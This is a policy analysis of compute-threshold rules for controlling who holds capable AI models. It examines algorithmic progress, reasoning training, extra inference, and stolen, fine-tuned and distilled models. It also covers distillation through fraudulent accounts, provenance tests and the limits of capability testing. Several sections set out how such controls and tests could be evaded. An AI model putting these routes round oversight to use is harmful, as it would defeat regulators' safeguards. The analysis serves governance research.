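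A factor of ten a year seems a reasonable working figure for a possession limit. A factor of three is possible but probably too low for catch-up, and the estimate of 60 depends too much on a few models.

### How far a threshold would have to fall

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now will match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. If it falls by a factor of ten each year, the same run will match one of 10²⁷ FLOP today, which is the cap that Aguirre proposes for all AI training. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold to keep the same abilities out of reach. The table starts from MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and its last column uses MIRI's assumption about chip speed.

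| Yearly progress | Threshold after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time for 16 H100s to reach the 2-year threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 81 days |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 10²² | 10²¹ | 7 days |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 hours |

MIRI's draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in a week two years later. To cover that model, the ban would also have to begin at 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft currently lets anyone train a model without permission.

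The bottom row shows what would follow if progress of 60 times a year continued for three years. Nobody has shown that it could, and the results of Gundlach and colleagues are a reason to doubt it for very small runs. Even the top row requires a 27-fold cut in three years. Barnett expects that if progress continues, compute-based controls will eventually become infeasible, for example when someone can train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

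### More ability from reasoning training

If better methods improved all new models about equally, regularly lowering the compute threshold could account for them. Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems step by step, is harder to account for because it adds much more ability per operation than pretraining does.

Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o this kind of training. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on difficult school mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have barely changed the scores. If GPT-4o had been 15 per cent below a compute threshold, o1 would have been below it too.

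Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated the gain by fitting a curve of scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. On the science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1. Estimates for other tests and models vary widely around a central figure of tenfold. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no improvement, and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken hardly benefited.

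A law that adds up all training compute, as the EU's does, can treat two models alike even when their abilities differ greatly because one developer spent more of the compute on reasoning training. A law could count each operation of reasoning training as ten, but the right multiplier would differ between mathematics and tasks involving photographs, and probably between biology and hacking. Epoch AI points out that researchers know little about how each kind of training contributes to ability, or how they interact.

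Some of the relevant compute is used outside the model's own training. Developers use other models to write training data, and for Microsoft's phi-4 this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. They also train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate this data, but Biden's executive order did not, and Epoch AI knows of no rule that counts the compute used to train reward models.

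Companies have already produced better models with less training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on its capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, with the change coming at roughly the same time as reasoning models.

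Reasoning training can also make a model that someone already holds much stronger. DeepSeek used it to train an experimental model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3, raising the score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used for the original pretraining. MIRI's draft addresses this problem with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which would have stopped that run. But this limit will also have to fall as developers learn to achieve the same gains with less compute.

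### Using more compute to run the model

Part of o1's improvement came from letting it work for longer on each question. Epoch AI's comparison of two Claude models suggests that the training itself and the longer thinking contributed about equally. Longer thinking uses inference compute, which training-compute thresholds do not include.

Inference compute can partly replace training compute. A user can have a model write a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute lets a model match one trained with about 100 times as much compute. The gains usually level off after that, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times as much inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. These figures come from a 2023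 analysis and may overstate the gains for models that already reason at length.

Using more compute for each answer is an expensive way for a company with millions of users to avoid a training threshold, but it is practical for someone who needs only a few good answers. A model efficiently trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 10¹¹ operations per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 10¹⁴. Using a thousand times as much compute brings the total to 10¹⁷ operations, which 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed can do in about 16 seconds. By the paper's estimate, the answer could be as good as one from a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

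Generating many answers and keeping the best one works best when a computer can check them. A program can test a thousand attempts to break into a computer and keep the one that succeeds, but it can't pick out the best of a thousand suggestions for growing a virus. Extra inference is therefore probably a greater problem for limits based on hacking than for limits based on biological weapons. Scher cites a study in which a successful exploit cost about $24.

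*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommends converting any extra inference into its training equivalent and adding that to a model's compute total. A regulator could apply this rule to a company's public service, but it makes little sense for possession, because the same file would be legal or illegal depending on how long its holder let it run. Regulators limiting possession would have to assume that holders will use a lot of inference and set the threshold lower to account for it. If extra inference can replace a hundredfold increase in training, a limit meant to cover the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have to start at 10²⁴ FLOP.

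### Hooker's objection and the replies

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the link between training compute and risk is too unstable to support fixed thresholds. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises her argument as saying that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. Ansari accepts much of this but would keep compute thresholds as a first filter.

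The results of Mertens and colleagues partly support Hooker. Training compute explained only 32 per cent of the differences in score across all 809 models. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th, after allowing for release date.

Defenders of thresholds can use the same study to argue that compute still predicts where the most capable models will appear. Among the best models, higher compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the industry made each operation only about 7.5 times as effective. Epoch AI expects new abilities to keep appearing first in the models that use the most compute. The evidence is weaker for 2026, since Anthropic trained several models that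 advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is a good reply for a rule that selects models for testing, because regulators want to find new dangers early. It doesn't help much with a limit on possession, which also has to cover the smaller models that will gain a dangerous ability after a large model has it.

Another reply is that officials can lower the threshold. MIRI's draft allows this, though governments may be under pressure to raise the threshold instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

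Lowering the threshold of a possession limit also affects files that people already hold lawfully. A cut from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone could download. It would also cover older models that have not become more dangerous, such as Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If a 2023 law had set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and officials cut it to 3.7 × 10²³ after training methods had become three times as efficient each year for three years, Falcon's holders would need a licence. A developer using 2026 methods could match Falcon with 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the new limit.

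A law could avoid this by judging each model against the threshold for the year it was trained. But a weights file doesn't contain a reliable date, so anyone could claim that a new model was old. Someone could also improve an old model with new methods. The law would need to treat the result as a new model, and an inspector would need to be able to recognise it as one.

MIRI mainly proposes to slow this progress by restricting research on better algorithms. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it expects inspectors to use a whitelist of techniques. Developers could use any algorithm that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would flag anything newer as a violation.

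The whitelist works only if inspectors can recognise a new technique in a developer's code. It also does nothing about runs below 10²² FLOP or on hidden chips. MIRI acknowledges it is gambling that illicit research won't produce a way to train a superintelligence with less than 10²² FLOP. The list would have to cover data as well. Patel and Han (2026) found in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that better data contributed more to the gains in their small-scale pretraining experiments than better model designs did. MIRI says its agreement would limit improvements in data only "to some extent".

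Research restrictions could still have a large effect. If the biggest improvements pay off only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, researchers limited to small runs will have trouble finding them. Barnett adds that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Inspectors could interview those researchers regularly about their work. But researchers might move to countries that refuse inspections, and AI systems that can do the research would make controls on people much less effective.

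Restricting research would keep a possession limit's threshold useful for longer, but the whitelist is hard to apply to a model after training. During a monitored run, inspectors can examine the code and data. A model file on a seized server shows the network's design but very little about the data or training methods. Research restrictions would also have to cover better tools and prompting methods, which improve a model's results without training. Many of these tools are ordinary software that people develop for harmless purposes.

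## Stolen, copied and distilled models

Someone who wants a powerful model can steal its weights, fine-tune an existing copy (train it a little further), or distil a stronger model by training a new one on its answers. In each case, somebody else paid for much of the compute behind the result. A compute rule therefore has to specify whether a model's total includes the compute used to train the models it came from, and an inspector has to be able to identify those models.

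### An exact copy

If a thief copies weights that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a possession limit of 10²⁵ FLOP covers the copy, though chip monitoring would not reveal it. A capability test of the copy would give the same result as a test of the original weights.

Missing training records matter least when the model is an exact copy. A computer can reduce any file to a short number called a cryptographic hash, and two different files will almost never have the same one. A developer could register each model's hash and training compute with a regulator without handing over the weights. An inspector who found a suspicious file could then use its hash to look up the training compute.

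But changing a single number in the file changes the hash completely. People have ordinary reasons to change the file, such as storing the weights in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The inspector then needs a way to show that two different files have the same origin.

### A fine-tuned copy

Fine-tuning can take so little compute that no proposed system of chip monitoring would detect it. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a public model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with step-by-step answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. It raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 27 to 50 per cent, and making the model think for longer raised it to 57 per cent.

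If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, that training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of MIRI's limit for post-training. MIRI's draft treaty would not require a cluster of the size used to be in a declared facility.

Training the original model took far more compute. Alibaba trained it on about 18 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. A rule that counted only the new training would miss nearly all the compute behind the model. A rule that added the two together would put the fine-tuned copy on the same side of the threshold as the original, which is sensible for deciding whether the law covers it. But fine-tuning barely changes the total, so the total doesn't show that the score has doubled.

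A capability test shows whether a modified copy of a model has gained new abilities, if somebody tests the copy. A regulator that tested only the original and listed it as harmless could be wrong about the copy.

### A distilled model

A distilled model, or student, has its own weights and can differ in size and design from the teacher it learned from. Companies routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. Distillation is a difficulty for a compute rule because a student trained with little compute may have learned from a teacher trained with a great deal.

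Suppose a student model is trained on answers from a teacher model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 2.1 trillion tokens, its training takes 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions. The teacher's answers are generated in its developer's data centre, where the work looks like any other customer's to a chip monitor. A capability test needs no information about the teacher, because it measures what the student can do.

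The student's developer collects 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Writing one token takes the teacher about two operations per parameter, or 10¹² FLOP, so the answers take

(16 × 10⁶) × 10³ × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

The table shows the student's total counted three ways. The last column gives the total assuming the teacher wrote all 2.1 trillion tokens of the student's training data.

| What the law counts | 16 million answers | All training data from the teacher |
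|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Plus the cost of writing the answers | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Plus the teacher's whole training | 1.001 × 10²⁶ | 1.02 × 10²⁶ |

Even a student trained entirely on the teacher's text stays well below 10²⁵ FLOP when the compute used to generate that text is added to the student's total. Including this compute looks like a fair compromise, since it counts only work done for the student. However, the compute needed to generate an answer depends on the teacher's size, while the answer's value also depends on how well the developer trained the teacher. Training the same teacher on twice as much data might have improved its answers, but each token would have taken the same compute to generate.

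Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total easily covers the student, but it also covers models that nobody is worried about. A small translation model trained with 10²¹ FLOP would have a total just above 10²⁶ if its data contained one paragraph written by a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The web now contains a lot of chatbot text, and developers who collect web pages cannot reliably remove it. Almost every new language model would therefore inherit the compute of the largest model whose text was in its data, and models trained on its output would inherit that compute too.

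Aguirre's proposal, which counts the larger model's compute, partly avoids this problem because it would ban every model above its cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. No lawful teacher would exceed the cap, so a student could exceed it only if it were distilled from an illegal model or trained with a lot of compute of its own. The problem is much worse if the law licenses models above the threshold and lets companies sell access to them.

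The s1 result is a reason not to exempt small amounts of text from a teacher model. A thousand chosen examples nearly doubled a mathematics score, while a model trained on web pages may have seen far more chatbot answers than that by accident. A law could instead count the teacher's training compute only when a developer deliberately used its answers. That is closer to what legislators care about, but it requires evidence of what the developer did, which a weights file does not contain.

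### How much ability a student gains

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first major reasoning model, compares two ways of training a public Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one copy with reinforcement learning, the method it had used for its own large model, and another on R1's answers, using about 800,000 examples. It also distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models.

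| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 32B, own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek's distilled 32B model achieved about 90% of its teacher's score in mathematics. It beat another copy of the same original model, which had learned by its own trial and error, by 26 points in mathematics but only 7 in science. DeepSeek did not train the two copies with equal amounts of compute, so the results don't show exactly how much compute distillation saves. The smallest distilled model kept much less of the teacher's ability, which suggests that a model must be a certain size to benefit fully from distillation.

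An earlier experiment was much less successful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. But the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

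The two results are compatible. The Qwen models had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and they learned from R1's examples to use it in long chains of reasoning. The weaker models of 2023 lacked much of the necessary knowledge, and could not get it from a few answers on other subjects. A student is therefore most likely to gain a dangerous ability if its starting model already has most of the relevant knowledge. Neither study tested dangerous abilities, so a regulator could not assume that a student can do whatever its teacher can.

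Distillation saves compute mainly when a developer has access to a teacher model that somebody else has already trained. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge and colleagues, found that if a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training usually gives a better result for the same total compute.

### Anthropic's account and the American advisory

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers, in violation of its terms. It counted over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mostly wanted help with programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic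 to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

These counts are evidence of how much the companies collected, but only weak evidence of how much their models improved. DeepSeek's share was about 1 per cent of the total, yet its 150,000 exchanges were 150 times the number of examples used to train s1. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with these companies, and it uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

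The American government made broader accusations on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

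Some details in the advisory should be read with caution. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Those models can't have contributed to the original R1, published in January 2025, though they may have contributed to later versions. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

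The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired by distillation. Adding the compute used to generate that data would barely change DeepSeek-V3's total training compute. Generating even 10 billion tokens with a teacher as large as the one in the example would take 10²² FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used for pretraining. If the agencies are right about how much DeepSeek benefited, most of the benefit came from training that other companies had paid for.

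China rejected the accusations the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts that Chinese companies have copied American models by fraud but thinks many people in Washington exaggerate how much this matters. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and expects that ending the fraud would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. In DeepSeek's own comparison, reinforcement learning alone improved the Qwen model and distillation improved it more, so both explanations could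 be partly right.

### Attempts to write distillation into law

New York came closest to giving distilled models the same legal status as the models they were distilled from. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, in March 2025. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or any model produced by "knowledge distillation" from such a model. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December counted a distilled model only if its own final training run cost more than $5 million.

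This clause covered only student models that were themselves expensive to train, which avoided the problem with accidental chatbot text. It would also have missed the student in the example. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $100,000, one-fiftieth of the clause's minimum.

The definition of distillation was also narrow. It covered supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and required the student model to be smaller than its teacher and have similar or equivalent capabilities. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which doesn't obviously fit that definition. The clause also excluded students of a distilled model, because the teacher itself had to be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

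Even if the act covered a student model, the model's developer might not have had any duties. The safety requirements applied only to "large developers", which had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that distilled models for $6 million each would have had to make 17 of them before the requirements applied. In practice, the clause would mainly have applied to large companies' smaller models.

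New York then removed the distillation clause, in amendments that Hochul had agreed with legislators and signed in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new definition of a frontier model copies California's almost word for word and also drops the cost threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The complaint was about the bill in general, so it doesn't show that anyone had tried the distillation clause and found it unworkable.

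The final law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still counts the original training run toward a fine-tuned model's compute, along with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But it defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that spends a few hours fine-tuning a frontier model therefore seems to have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. A thief who trains nothing would not be one either. A possession limit could use the law's definition of a frontier model but would need to apply to anyone who holds one.

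The amendments also changed what developers must report about theft. The 2025 version required them to report stolen weights as a safety incident if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The final version's clause on stolen weights applies only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Such reports would come far too late for a possession limit, because officials need to know about a theft before they can look for the copies.

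The European Union uses different rules for distilled and modified models. For a distilled model, it adds the compute used to generate the training data. In the example, this raises the total from 1.0 to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which doesn't change the outcome. The student's developer may have trouble calculating the figure, since companies often don't publish how many parameters their models use.

Under EU rules, someone who modifies a model can become its provider if the extra training reaches a third of the compute used to train the original. This rarely happens, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the compute at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with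 systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

A threshold of a third of the original training compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. DeepSeek used only a fifth of V3's pretraining compute to produce R1-Zero, which was far better at mathematics. The EU can tolerate this weakness because the original provider still has duties for the original model. Under a possession limit, whoever has the modified copy may be the only person officials can hold responsible for it.

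Congress has considered a rule based on how someone obtained the training data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The definition covers getting round access controls, using false credentials and breaking terms that forbid training on the outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of queries, or from their timing relative to another model's development. Training that follows the owner's terms is exempt.

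Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the bill would have the government assess these attacks, publish a list of the foreign entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but calls for changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

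The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Johnson reported in October that lawmakers had proposed another bill, for federal guidance on distillation attacks (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Zhou found that the government had not yet put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). American companies need a licence to export to organisations on that list.

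A rule against unauthorised extraction protects the owner of the teacher model, but it would be a poor trigger for a possession limit. It would cover a poetry model whose developer had used false accounts, but not a student model that could help make a weapon if its developer had permission to train it. The bill also targets foreign entities, so an American would not break it merely by keeping a downloaded copy of a model made by extraction.

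### Testing where a model came from

A compute rule that counts inherited compute needs a way to trace a model back to its source. Researchers have good methods for tracing copied weights, because two models trained from separate random starting points end up with different weights even if they learn from the same text, and fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly.

A network's hidden units can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to test statistically whether two models started separately. The test compares the two models' weights, then repeats the comparison many times with one model's units shuffled. If the models started separately, the original order should match no better than a shuffled one, so it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance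 of beating 999 shuffled versions.

"Independence Tests for Language Models" reports tests for a common origin on all 210 pairs among 21 public models. The tests correctly identified every related pair, including cases with a lot of later fine-tuning. A second test, which compares the models' internal activity, also works when their designs differ. It traced parts of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had made the smaller model by removing parts of the larger one and training the result further.

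A match between two models' weights shows that they share an ancestor, not that either was stolen. Two companies' models will also match if both were fine-tuned from the same public model. To identify a stolen closed model, an inspector needs access to the original weights or a developer willing to run the comparison. After finding a match, the inspector can use the ancestor's recorded training compute as a minimum for the inspected model, and so apply a compute rule without the holder's records.

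Tests that use only a model's answers are less reliable. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tried one on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. It found 80 to 90 per cent of the models derived from another model, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive results were correct. An error rate of 5 to 10 per cent among positive results is tolerable for choosing which files to examine more closely, but too high to convict someone. The rate would also rise if most of the models tested were not derived from another.

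A developer's training records can make this evidence much stronger. Models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this tendency to check whether a suspect model's predictions followed the order in which another model had seen its training data. They tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of public models. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong match occurring by chance was about one in a hundred million or less.

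None of these methods suits a student model with its own weights. If its developer started from random weights, a comparison of the student's weights with the teacher's should find no relationship, which would be correct because none were copied. If the developer started from a public model, a weight comparison should identify that model instead. For example, the distilled 32B model in DeepSeek's experiment should match Qwen, although DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train it to reason.

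Evidence of distillation has to come from the student's behaviour. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a short list of candidates. Shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence, but students did imitate their teachers' grammatical patterns. These patterns could help an inspector who already suspects a particular teacher. They are weaker evidence that distillation took place, because a model may have learned them from web pages or from another model with the same teacher. A model may also introduce itself as ChatGPT for these innocent reasons.

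Watermarks give clearer evidence that one model was trained on another's output. A developer can make a model favour certain words in a secret statistical pattern that readers don't notice. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on such text picks up traces of the pattern. With access to the trained model's weights, they could detect these traces when only 5 per cent of its fine-tuning text was watermarked, with a probability of less than one in 100,000 of getting such a result by chance. The developer of the original model has to add the watermark before anyone collects the text, so the method doesn't work on older answers.

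Fedasiuk reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July 2026 that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. If Bessent meant statistical watermarks, they are strong evidence that the Chinese models learned from text generated by American models, but the evidence is much weaker if he meant similar phrasing or models that misidentify themselves as American ones. Even a statistical watermark would not prove that a company had collected the text by fraud, since customers publish chatbot answers online.

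The best evidence of deliberate distillation is usually in the records of the teacher model's developer, which an inspector with only the student model's weights does not have. Anthropic identified the three companies from account and network data, with some help from other firms, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers.

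## How far a capability test can be trusted

An inspector who finds a distilled or modified model without its records can still load it and test it. If the model breaks into a well-protected test computer, it has the ability to do so, but a failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because the inspector may have written a poor prompt, provided too few tools or stopped the test too soon. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. How close the score is to the model's full ability depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting its best performance.

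### Fifty failures in a row

Suppose an inspector gives a model 50 attempts at a hacking task and it fails every time. If its true chance of success is *p* on each attempt, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The largest *p* that would still produce this result 5 per cent of the time is given by

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The inspector can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate is below about 5.8 per cent. Even a lower rate can be dangerous if the user can keep trying. With a 2 per cent chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

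1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A model that fails all 50 trials could still have a success rate as high as 5.8 per cent per attempt, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 99.75 per cent chance of at least one success. To show with 95 per cent confidence that 100 attempts have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a success, an inspector would need to see about 5,800 failures in a row.

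Testers normally make far fewer attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs for each task. If all six fail, the model's success rate on that task could still be as high as 39 per cent. METR's overall results are more precise because they combine more than a hundred tasks.

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is often untrue. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A score of 2 per cent on 50 tasks could come from a model that always solves one task and never solves the other 49. Someone who used that model for one of the 49 could try 100 times and fail every time.

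Repeated attempts help less when each failure is a serious setback. A failed break-in may alert the target, and a failed laboratory procedure can use up weeks of work. A capability limit therefore has to state a success rate as well as a task. A 2 per cent success rate might justify restricting a model that can attack software with little effort and in private, but it would matter much less for a slow laboratory procedure.

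### How much better elicitation adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare different kinds of elicitation on one scale. It used published results to estimate how much extra training compute would have improved a model as much as each technique did. One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a calendar. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning took roughly 0.1 per cent of the compute used for Toolformer's original training. Asking a model to think step by step required no extra training, and on many tests it helped more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have.

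Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the original researchers may have chosen tests that suited their techniques. The scale also breaks down where extra training compute hardly improves the score. One estimate, for a mathematics test, was a factor of 1.2 million. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models, so the figures are more useful as a record of past gains than for estimating how much a 2026 test misses.

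Recent experiments have focused on how long testers let a model work. Testers set this limit as a budget of tokens, which covers everything the model reads and writes during a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised this budget far above the usual level. Their main experiment used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could keep working after submitting an answer and submit another, up to 999 times. In half the runs, they were told whether each answer was right.

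| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the experiment | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
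| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because the tests' usual budgets were already large. That doesn't explain the HealthBench result, where a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than it looks, because the experiment used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

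The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether they had succeeded and 8.3 when they weren't. Someone who can't recognise a correct answer will therefore gain less from a large budget than these scores suggest.

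A hacker can usually tell when an attack has worked, and raising a model's token budget brings large gains in hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a collaboration with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. In a separate AISI study of simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

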